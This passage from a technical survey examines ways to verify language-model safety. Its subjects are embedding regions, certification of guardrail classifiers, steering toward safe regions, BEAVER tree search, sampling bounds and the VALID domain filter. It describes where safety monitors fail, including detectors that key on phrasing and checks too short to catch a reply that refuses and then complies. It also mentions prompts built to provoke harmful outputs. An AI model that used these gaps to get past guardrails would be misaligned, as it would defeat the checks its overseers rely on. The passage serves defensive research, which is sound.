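Before retraining, no threshold could accept the third sentence and reject the first. Afterwards, any threshold between 0.58 and 0.85 sorted all three correctly. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, while the average on general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, although document retrieval declined more. On the hardest negation test, which asks the encoder to match two contrasting queries to the right documents, the retrained model still got 59% of cases wrong. Treating hedged sentences as matches is a decision about meaning that pulls "I will probably go" towards "I will go". It could therefore make it harder for a region to distinguish "should"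 from "must", or "probably Canberra" from "Canberra".

Alshehri and colleagues suggest handling the logic outside the similarity score. They used CLIP to estimate the probability $p$ that an image contains an object, and scored "no umbrella" as $1 - p$. This ranked images correctly 89% of the time. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle language better, most of them specifically for negation, were correct 9% to 19% of the time. For text, one could similarly use embeddings to find the sentence that addresses the question, then use a separate test, such as entailment, to determine whether it asserts or denies the answer.

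### Properties that suit a region

A region of embedding space is most promising when topic decides whether a response is acceptable. The eight encoders in Cao had an average correlation of 0.87 with human similarity ratings, which mostly reflect shared subject matter, and Sinha's method separated out answers to the wrong question without error. A region could reasonably define acceptable answers for a bank's chatbot that must talk only about banking, with a labelled sample to measure its errors.

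Regions also suit requirements about wording. In Frias's balanced design, all nine encoder configurations distinguished closely worded pairs from differently worded ones with an AUROC of at least 0.975. A region could therefore be used to check that a reply stays close to the wording of an approved text. Regions may also work for requirements about style, particularly with a learned direction, but the sentiment results are only indirect evidence for this.

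Stock refusals fall between these cases. If a system should always decline in roughly the same words, a tight region around the embedding of those words would accept small variations that a fixed string would reject. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) trains a linear classifier on embeddings to sort refusals into categories. But "I can help with that" differs from "I can't help with that" by a single negation, so the region needs a second check for reversed meaning. The region also needs testing on long responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, since one vector represents the whole text.

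A region built from similarity is poorly suited to checking truth, quantity or negation. If a model answers wrongly 10% of the time, and the region accepts wrong answers at the rates Frias measured for the LlamaIndex component, between 4% and 8.5% of all responses would be wrong but accepted. A tighter proof about the generator would not reduce that share. A learned direction or a retrained encoder may reduce it, but either one is in effect a trained judge and needs to be tested like one.

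## Does a region of a model's internal representations define harmful text any better?

General-purpose sentence encoders arrange texts largely by topic and wording, so regions drawn in their space include texts with the opposite meaning and wrong answers. Training a model to detect harm should instead group harmful texts together whatever their subject. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by defining harmful text as a region in the last hidden layer of a guardrail classifier, a model that screens messages going into or coming out of a chatbot. The goal is to prove that the classifier flags every point in the region.

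### Verifying only the final layer

These classifiers have two parts. A transformer reads the text and turns it into a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called a hidden state. A final layer, the head, then computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is called the sigmoid. The classifier flags a text if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

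Kezins and colleagues verify only the head, the part of the model after the last transformer layer. This avoids the loose bounds that come from verifying a whole transformer, but the proof doesn't cover how the model turns a text into a vector.

For a hyper-rectangle, a box in many dimensions, the calculation is short and exact. If coordinate $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest weighted sum in the box is

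$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i:\, w_i \ge 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{i:\, w_i < 0} w_i u_i.$$

Each term involves a different coordinate, so one can minimise the terms separately by taking the lower end of the coordinate's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The sigmoid is increasing, so $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is the lowest score in the box.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, $b$ is zero, the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3, and the second runs from 0 to 1. The lowest sum is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. The box passes if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.8, in which case the corner (1, 1) is a counterexample.

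### Rectangles and mixtures

To build a region, the group runs known harmful texts through the classifier and keeps one hidden state per text. They use the last token's state for GPT-2 and Llama, which process text from left to right, and the first token's state for BERT, which processes text in both directions.

Their simplest region is a single rectangle around all these points, rotated like Casadio and colleagues' boxes around paraphrases. Rotating the weights the same way leaves every score unchanged. A second version groups the points into dense clusters with the HDBSCAN algorithm, then draws a rectangle around each cluster. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

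The third construction replaces hard edges with probabilities. A Gaussian mixture describes the points as a blend of $K$ bell-shaped clouds, where cloud $c$ has weight $\pi_c$, centre $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes its spread. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so each cloud gives a bell curve of values for $w \cdot x + b$. The certificate is the share of the mixture that the classifier flags:

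$$P = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{-1}(\tau) - (w \cdot \mu_c + b)}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma_c\, w}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma^{-1}(\tau) = \ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ is the threshold before the sigmoid. If there is one cloud whose sums average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to 1.39, and about 95% of the curve lies above it.

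### Tests on three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained guardrail classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, then built the regions from a different dataset, *ToxiGen* (2022). It contains over 274,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. The regions therefore define "harmful" narrowly and don't cover, for example, instructions for making weapons.

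The group drew each region around 9,900 harmful texts and tested it on another 100 harmful and 100 benign ones. For the certificates, they redrew the regions with all 10,000 harmful texts. They used two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold best balances catching harmful texts and not flagging benign ones, and the "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful text in the evaluation set. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

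Every rectangle configuration failed, whether it used one rectangle or many, because all three classifiers had a counterexample at both thresholds. At the optimal threshold, the mixture certificates covered 90% of the modelled harmful mass for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

The single rectangle for GPT-2 contained 83% of the held-out harmful texts, but the one for Llama contained only 23%. Dividing Llama's rectangle into clusters raised this to 28% at most. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model's representations of harm are spread over a vast area.

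Much of the difference may simply come from the number of dimensions. On any one axis, a new value is equally likely to take any rank among the $n$ old values and itself, and it falls outside the box only if it is the lowest or the highest. If the axes are independent, the chance of landing inside on all of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}.$$

For 9,900 texts, this gives 86% with the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 44% with Llama's 4,096. The estimate for GPT-2 is close to the measured figure. The estimate for Llama is still too high, so Llama's representations may have some further peculiarity, but a large drop was to be expected. A tighter convex shape would capture even less. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex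 hull of existing data.

A mixture for Llama captured up to 97% of the held-out harmful texts. But the group counted a text as inside if its density was above the 5th percentile, so any mixture that fits reasonably well should capture about 95%.

### Why every rectangle failed

Each single rectangle was bound to contain a counterexample, because it was drawn around all the texts, including those the classifier misclassified. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on these texts, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds. They take the low scores as confirmation that the failures are more than an artefact of the geometry. The misclassified texts are real, but running the classifier on 10,000 texts is enough to find them, and would also show how many there are. The argument that a counterexample was inevitable is weaker for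 the clustered rectangles, because HDBSCAN can leave unusual points out of every cluster.

A single rectangle would probably have failed even without those texts, because its worst corner combines the worst value on every axis. With 10,000 roughly Gaussian points, the rectangle extends about 3.9 standard deviations below the average on each axis. If all $d$ axes contribute equally to the variation in the weighted sum, the corner lies $3.9\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations below the average sum. That distance is over 100 standard deviations for 768 dimensions and about 250 for 4,096, whereas hardly any real text would be more than four below. The distance is smaller if a few axes dominate, but a classifier could fail this test even if it flagged every existing harmful text.

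Passing may not be desirable either. The group reports a precision of 56% for GPT-2's rectangle. If precision is defined in the usual way, about 65 of the 100 benign texts fell inside the rectangle, along with 83 of the harmful ones. A classifier that passed on this rectangle would have to flag all 65 benign texts.

### A counterexample may correspond to no text

Kezins and colleagues could not turn their counterexample vectors back into prompts. They call this "fundamentally impossible" because one vector compresses the whole text, but that is too strong as a general claim. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in models such as GPT-2, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. So in principle that vector identifies its prompt, although nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt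 from the vector alone.

Existing methods for recovering text from hidden states work one token at a time and need the hidden states at every position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used this approach to reconstruct up to 97.5% of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly. A counterexample from a rectangle is only one vector, so it doesn't provide all the hidden states these methods need.

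The more serious problem is that there may be no prompt to recover, which is the embedding gap again in a different vector space. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so only finitely many vectors can occur at the last token, while a rectangle contains infinitely many points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call the unreachable parts of the space "holes". A corner that combines the extreme values of many different texts almost certainly lies in one.

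An unreachable counterexample could still matter if a real text came close to it. If a text's vector is within distance $r$ of the corner, their weighted sums differ by at most $\|w\|\,r$, so the classifier would also miss a text that is close enough. Mishra and colleagues rule out exact matches for altered vectors, but their theorems don't show how close a real prompt can come. To show that attackers could exploit a counterexample, someone would have to find such a text.

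### What the mixture certificates measure

The mixture certificates avoid impossible corners by giving them almost no weight, but they replace the set of harmful texts with a fitted distribution. One can check the fit by comparing each certificate with the share of held-out harmful texts that the classifier actually flagged:

| Classifier | Threshold | Mixture certificate | Harmful texts flagged |
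|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (optimal) | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 0.48 (optimal) | 55% | 86% |
| BERT | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100% | 100% |

The figures of 100% in the last column are guaranteed because the pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among those same texts. A new text from the same source has only about a 1% chance of scoring below the lowest of 100 scores, but Llama's certificate implies that 20% of harmful texts score below the threshold. The mixture therefore seems to describe Llama's scores badly.

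One possible reason is that the group treated the dimensions within each cloud as independent, because Llama has too many dimensions for them to estimate how they vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and always move in opposite directions by equal amounts. Their sum never changes, but a fit that ignores the correlation gives it a variance of 2. This kind of error can put much of the modelled mass below the threshold.

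BERT's mixture has a single Gaussian cloud with full covariance. This fit preserves the average and variance of the weighted sums, which are all the certificate depends on. Computing the certificate is therefore equivalent to fitting a bell curve to the weighted sums of the 10,000 texts and measuring the area above the threshold. Counting the texts above the threshold would give the share to within about one percentage point, without assuming a bell curve. The gap between 55% and 86% suggests that the bell curve fits poorly or that the held-out texts differ from the rest.

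Even the certificate of 100% doesn't cover every text, since one known harmful text scored 0.070 when the threshold was 0.13. A Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so the 100% must be rounded. Like any average over a distribution, the certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who keeps using one low-scoring text.

### What independent standard does the region supply?

ToxiGen's labels come from outside the classifier, but the classifier's own transformer determines which other texts fall between the labelled ones. Kezins and colleagues trained the transformer and the head together. If the transformer places a new, veiled insult among harmless texts, the insult's vector may lie outside the harmful region, and the mistake does not affect the certificate. In the extreme case, a transformer could map every text to the same vector, shrinking the region to one point. A head that scored that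 point 0.99 would then pass verification while flagging every message.

A pass therefore shows only that the head is consistent with the transformer's arrangement of the texts. That arrangement may not reflect harm, and the evidence from similar detectors is discouraging. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last-layer hidden states of general chat models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on texts from the same collections as the training data, but one of those for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection not used in training.

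To find out what the detectors had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the dangerous part of each request and kept the sentence form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The detectors still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences malicious. When the researchers reworded them to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%. The detectors also flagged 40% to 80% of benign questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

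These detectors used models that nobody had fine-tuned to recognise harm, so a trained guardrail may do better. But the result shows that a region can separate its test data almost perfectly and still enclose requests phrased like the training examples instead of harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out more generally that reading a property from a model's activations gives correlational evidence.

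An independent check needs texts and labels that were not used to train the classifier or draw the region. One could collect harmful texts from other sources, have people label them and their rewordings, and count how many of those labeled harmful have vectors inside the region. Repeating the count on benign texts with similar phrasing would show how often the region includes harmless text. The region's measured error rate would then go into the certificate's error budget, as any other judge's would.

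### From prompts to responses

The construction could also define an output set. Let $h(p, y)$ be the hidden state after the classifier has read the prompt $p$ and the response $y$, and let $R$ be the harmful region. The acceptable responses are

$$Y_p = \{y : h(p, y) \notin R\}.$$

The prompt has to be included because "Yes, that's safe" can be good or deadly advice, depending on the question. The labels would also have to refer to the response. The data in Kezins and colleagues' study are exchanges, and one low-scoring example they print pairs a prompt full of sexist remarks with a reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area. A guardrail for prompts should flag the remarks, but the reply is arguably harmless.

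The worst-case formula would be less useful for responses. Each response has one vector, so an oracle can test directly whether that vector lies in $R$. Proving that a head flags all of $R$ would show only that two definitions of harm agree. The verifier would still need to bound how often the generator's responses fall in $R$.

Developers already apply linear heads to responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that classifies whole exchanges from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. It was trained on labels from another classifier, so its definition of harm partly comes from that classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a simple version that averages the linear scores of all the tokens. This average equals the score of the average vector, so the worst-case formula would also apply to a rectangle of average vectors. But Kezins and colleagues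 point out that the safety claims for Constitutional Classifiers rest on attempted attacks rather than proofs about regions.

The closest research on responses uses safe regions to change what a model generates. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a polytope, a region bounded by flat planes, from texts labeled safe or unsafe. If the hidden state leaves the polytope during generation, their system looks for a nearby point inside and continues from there. Across nine kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama2-7B and from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral-8B. However, the system made Ministral's output incoherent under many attacks, which may account for part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues say they lack a rigorous theory of the method.

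A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), found that two planes were usually enough for each category of harm. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B was about 95% to 99%, but only on data from the same collection as the training examples. Wang and colleagues' detectors did as well on that kind of test.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, allow curved boundaries and correct the hidden state at each token. They train on labels for whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, even in a harmless opening. Their guarantee holds only if the learned boundary captures the intended property, so it assumes what a definition of harm would have to supply.

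Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, prove a stronger result. Under their conditions, a toxicity score stays a fixed distance below its limit throughout generation. The proof treats the transformer's layers as a continuous process and leaves out the random choice of tokens, so they do not claim that the result holds for deployed models.

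Steering also reintroduces the embedding gap. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a typical steering vector almost surely produces hidden states that no prompt can produce. The theorem may not apply exactly to these systems, because their corrections vary from token to token, but the corrections can still produce hidden states unlike those used to learn the boundary. For such states, being inside the safe region doesn't guarantee that the text is safe.

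Nazeri and colleagues use hidden states but avoid this dependence. They subtract the average hidden state of harmless example responses from that of harmful ones, and use the resulting direction to steer a search towards harmful responses. They still judge each response with a separate oracle and compute its probability with the unmodified model. If the direction is wrong, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the lower bound on the probability of harm is weaker, but it is still valid for that oracle.

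## What can be proved once the inputs and outputs are fixed?

Once someone has chosen the prompts and an oracle, verification requires no further judgement about meaning. The remaining task is to determine how much of the model's probability falls on responses that the oracle accepts. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so every method has some limitation. Some methods handle only short responses or a single prompt, and others give results that hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

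### Growing a tree of partial responses

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in December 2025 and have since revised, verifies one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty response and adding one token at each branch. Running the model once on a partial response (a forward pass) gives the probability of each possible next token.

The leaves of the tree are the points where its branches currently end. Some are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a partial response, a forward pass adds its continuations to the tree. If it is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it.

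In an invented example, a model is asked whether it is a robot, and the oracle accepts only a clear confirmation:

| Leaf chosen | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1.00 | Continues with "Yes" (0.90), "No" (0.07) or something else (0.03) | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes", unfinished | 0.90 | Ends there (0.85) or goes on (0.05) | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes", complete | 0.85 | Oracle accepts | 0.85 | 1 |
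| "No", unfinished | 0.07 | Ends there (0.06) or goes on (0.01) | 0.85 | 1 |
| "No", complete | 0.06 | Oracle rejects | 0.85 | 0.94 |

After three forward passes, 0.85 of the probability satisfies the property, 0.06 violates it and 0.09 is unresolved. The bounds on the probability of an acceptable response are

$$P_{\text{low}} = \sum_{s\ \text{accepted}} \mu_p(s), \qquad P_{\text{high}} = 1 - \sum_{s\ \text{rejected}} \mu_p(s).$$

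The lower bound assumes that the oracle would reject everything unresolved, and the upper bound assumes that it would accept it all. Both bounds are sound after every step because each possible response is either already a leaf or a continuation of exactly one unresolved leaf. The search can therefore stop at any time and still give valid bounds.

If the prompt is required to reach 0.95, BEAVER certifies it as risky, since even the best case gives 0.94. With a requirement of 0.80, BEAVER would certify it as safe. With a requirement of 0.90, BEAVER could not yet certify it as either and would have to continue the search.

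Always expanding the most probable leaf takes the fewest expansions to leave no unresolved leaf with a probability above a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Adding tokens can never make a partial response more probable, so if a response has a probability above $\varepsilon$, every beginning of it does too. Any verifier of this kind has to expand every partial response with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and BEAVER expands only these. There are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them at each length, so 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001 require fewer than 32,000 forward passes in total.

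The tolerance limits the probability of each leaf, so the unresolved leaves can add up to a large total. Wadhwa and colleagues give a toy example in which a model answers with shell commands and the oracle forbids the dangerous ones. The search stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability below 0.08, but together these leaves total 0.33, and the bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. Rejecting a forbidden command as soon as it appears, rather than when the response ends, would lower the upper bound to 0.83.

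Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, which widens the interval but keeps it sound.

### What BEAVER certified

The group tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with system instructions designed to provoke a bad response. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. Added up over the five models, the results were:

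| Task | The oracle rejects a response if | Token limit | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky prompts compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | it contains one of 3,294 listed email addresses | 16 | 768 | 641 | 91 | About equal |
| Code | it matches a rule for insecure C or C++ | 32 | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxicity | a classifier scores any beginning of it at 0.5 or more | 32 | 969 | 218 | 313 | 7.6 times as many |

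The models' rankings depended on the task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity (54 of 300), but it had 103 for code, more than the larger Qwen3 model.

The last column compares BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated sample doesn't tighten them. On the privacy task, where a few responses hold most of the probability, sampling reached nearly the same verdicts but needed about 13 times as many forward passes. Toxic responses are spread over many wordings. BEAVER can reject all the responses that share a toxic beginning at once, while the sampling verifier subtracts only the one response it drew. Part of the 7.6-fold gain therefore probably comes from the kind of oracle used.

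The gain also applies only when the result has to be certain. The sampling verifier is allowed 2,500 forward passes, which is enough to generate at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If half of 78 responses were toxic, we could conclude by ordinary statistics, with 95% confidence, that the rate of acceptable responses is below 0.65, which is easily enough to call the prompt risky.

Safety is often harder to prove than risk. With a threshold of 0.9, the verifier can certify risk once it finds rejected responses with a total probability just over 0.1, but to certify safety it must find accepted responses with a total probability of 0.9. This is especially hard for refusals, because a model can word them in so many ways. In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues had reasoning models write out their reasoning on the toxicity prompts, then verified the answers that could follow. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking,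 301 of the reasoning texts contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as safe after only one of them and as risky after nine, and reached no verdict on the other 291. Most of the refusals may have been good, but each wording was too improbable for the search to reach.

Lowering the tolerance resolves more prompts but takes much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of prompts left unresolved from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to about 6,100. At the usual settings, a code or toxicity prompt takes about two minutes.

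A "safe" verdict also covers only the first 16 or 32 tokens, because BEAVER treats a response that reaches the token limit as complete. This is reasonable for the code task, where the insecure line usually comes immediately. But a check this short would not detect a chatbot that declines for two sentences and then gives the instructions.

The certificates apply to sampling at temperature 1. When Qwen3-4B always took the most likely token instead, the verdict changed for 163 of the 300 code prompts, mostly from open to safe. The proofs also assume exact probabilities, but the software running the model returned slightly different numbers each time, so repeated runs with identical settings disagreed on 3 to 6 prompts out of 300.

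### Proving that a harmful response is possible

A tolerance of 0.001 is far too coarse to detect a response that occurs once in a million attempts. Nazeri and colleagues published a method for such cases in July 2026. It searches the same kind of tree, but steers the search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm.

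For the question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Nazeri and colleagues allowed responses of up to 128 tokens and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. With ordinary sampling, they found no harmful response and could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of harm was between zero and 9.2%. With the search at its most successful setting, they proved that this probability was at least 4.3 in 100 million.

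Such a bound can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe, because safety requires an upper limit on harm and this method gives no information about the branches it has not explored. A bound of zero means only that the search found no harmful responses. Even the positive result for the Wi-Fi question does not establish whether harm occurs once in 23 million responses or once in 11.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of two tasks and two models. Of these 200 cases, their version certified 51 as risky and none as safe, while BEAVER certified 92 as risky and 43 as safe. Nazeri and colleagues' method is intended for much rarer events than those in this test, where "risky" means that more than a tenth of the probability falls on bad outputs. The test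 therefore suits BEAVER, and the two methods are better seen as complementary.

### Temporal formulas on a truncated tree

Engineers often describe requirements in temporal logic, which has operators for how a system behaves over time. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply one such logic to text generation with a tool called LLMCHECKER. PCTL stands for probabilistic computation tree logic. Two of its expressions are

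$$P(F\,\varphi) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G\,\varphi),$$

the probability that $\varphi$ becomes true at some point, and the probability that it stays true throughout. The condition $\varphi$ refers to a score that a program computes for the text so far, such as its readability or the balance of male and female terms.

LLMCHECKER treats each partial text as a state and passes the resulting tree of states to Storm, an existing program for checking probabilistic systems. To limit the tree's size, it follows only the most likely tokens at each step, until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has taken $k$ of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a state where generation stops.

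The results are exact for this truncated process but not for the model itself. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. The probability of reaching a text that leaned male was 3.65%. Each step can drop 20% of the probability, or more if the limit of 15 tokens applies first, so as little as $0.8^5$, or 33%, may remain after five steps even if that limit never applies. If the dead end doesn't count as leaning male, 3.65% is a valid lower bound for the full model, but the true figure could be much higher. A result of zero, which BERT and Gemma-7B gave on the same test, doesn't prove that the full model never produces such text. BEAVER avoids this problem because its upper bound includes any probability it drops.

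The Mistral tree had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. Gross and colleagues checked texts of up to ten tokens, with a stricter limit of three options per step for the longest. BEAVER's trees for 32-token responses had only a few thousand nodes on average, because it extends the most likely branches first and leaves the others unexplored.

The temporal operators make requirements easier to write, but an oracle can express any formula that has only one of them, because an oracle that reads the complete response can check every prefix of it. BEAVER's toxicity oracle does this, so it already expresses an "always" property.

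Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock". All the tree-based results so far hold for one exact prompt, and this test shows that they may reveal little about a close paraphrase.

### Certificates from sampled prompts

Sampling can cover many prompts and long responses at the same time. One draws prompts independently from a distribution $D$, generates a response to each, and counts how many the oracle rejects. Clopper and Pearson worked out in 1934 how to turn such a count into a guarantee. If $j$ of $n$ responses fail, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the value of $q$ that solves

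$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $j$ failures or fewer if the true rate is $q$. With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, so for 299 prompts

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/299} \approx 0.01.$$

If the model failed more than 1% of the time, a run of 299 successes would have a probability below 5%, so such a run gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. With one failure in 299 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides the 5% between a lower and an upper bound and gives an upper bound of 1.2% for 299 successes.

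Longer responses increase only the computation needed to run the model, but a stricter guarantee requires many more prompts. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million.

The 1% is an average over $D$, so some prompts can fail much more often. The 95% holds only if testers fix the number of prompts in advance, because someone who stops whenever the results look good will obtain too many favourable certificates. If they use the failures to improve the model, they need new prompts for the next test.

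Sampling can also be combined with BEAVER, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with Lumos. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts for each task, used BEAVER to decide whether each one was risky, and computed a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval from the number of risky prompts. The verdict on each prompt is certain, and only the step from the sample to the distribution is statistical. On the privacy task, a prompt is risky if the model outputs a listed email address more than 10% of the time. Gemma-3-12B had the fewest risky prompts, 145 of 300, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.6% to 54.1%. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are therefore risky at 95% confidence.

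The paper's introduction extends the 42% to all tasks, but the results support this only for privacy. The lowest figure for any model is 27% on code and 14% on toxicity. The privacy distribution is also narrow. It contains 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests and variations on a single set of instructions that present the model as a tool for restoring damaged records. The 42% applies to these prompts and may not hold for other attempts to extract addresses.

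### A bound that holds for every prompt

The methods so far do not cover prompts that nobody listed or that $D$ rarely produces. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) obtains a bound for every possible prompt by changing the system. Its method, VALID, is meant for chatbots that should stay within one subject, such as medicine.

VALID uses two language models. The general model $L$ writes the responses. The reference model $G$, which the paper calls the guide, is much smaller and has learned only from texts on the permitted subject. When a user sends a prompt $x$, $L$ proposes a response $y$ with $N$ tokens, and the system accepts it only if

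$$\frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le 2^{kN},$$

where $k$ sets how strict the filter is. After a rejection, $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times in all. If every attempt fails, the system declines to answer. For the combined system $M$, the bound is

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The bound holds because the system accepts a response $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Each of the at most $T$ attempts therefore produces $y$ with at most that probability.

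The user cannot influence the probability that the reference model gives a response, because $G$ never sees the prompt. Suppose $G$ gives each token of a ten-token off-topic sentence a probability of 0.01, and let $k = 2$ and $T = 1$. The bound is $2^{20} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$. An attacker may find a prompt that makes $L$ almost certain to write this sentence, but that raises the ratio far above the limit, and the system rejects the response. For an on-topic sentence of the same length to which $G$ gives 0.05 per token, the bound is about $10^{-7}$, so the system can produce it with a much higher probability.

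Any particular long sentence is improbable, so a small bound is not impressive by itself. Emde and colleagues therefore compared the bounds with the probability that $L$ would write the same off-topic responses to their ordinary prompts. In their medical test, the bound was typically about $10^{24}$ times smaller than this probability.

This protection requires training $G$ on suitable texts and running it on every proposed response, and further attempts take more time. The filter also rejects some good answers. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and $G$ had 184 million parameters. Lowering the bound to $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic response in a test collection meant rejecting about 15% of genuine medical answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% with a bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

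The bound applies to each forbidden response separately, which makes it weaker than it may sound. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, and they recommend a bound of about $10^{-9}$. That works out if there is only one forbidden response. With 1,000 of them, the same bound would allow more than 300 a year. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses with $N$ tokens gives

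$$2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that $G$ writes one of them. For 50 tokens and $k = 2$, the first factor is about $10^{30}$, so the sum is useful only if $G(F_N)$ is well below $10^{-30}$. Emde and colleagues do not attempt the sum, and check the bound on a finite collection of off-topic texts instead.

The guarantee also applies only to $L$ combined with the filter. If a company publishes the weights of $L$, anyone can run $L$ without the filter. BEAVER's certificates would still be valid because they describe the model itself.

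### How the guarantees compare

| Method | Input set | Output set | Guarantee | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | One prompt | Responses the oracle accepts | Certain lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable response | 16 or 32 tokens in tests |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Responses the oracle does not flag | Certain lower bound on the probability of a flagged response | Up to 128 tokens in tests |
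| LLMCHECKER | One prompt | Texts whose scores satisfy a temporal formula | Exact probability for the truncated tree only | 2 to 10 tokens in tests |
| Sampling | Distribution over prompts | Responses the oracle accepts | Upper bound on the average failure rate, at a stated confidence | Any |
| BEAVER with sampled prompts | Distribution over prompts | Responses the oracle accepts | Bounds on the share of prompts certified risky, at a stated confidence | 16 or 32 tokens in tests |
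| VALID | Every prompt | No fixed set; $G$ sets a limit for each response | Certain upper bound on the probability of each single response | Any, but the bound varies with length |

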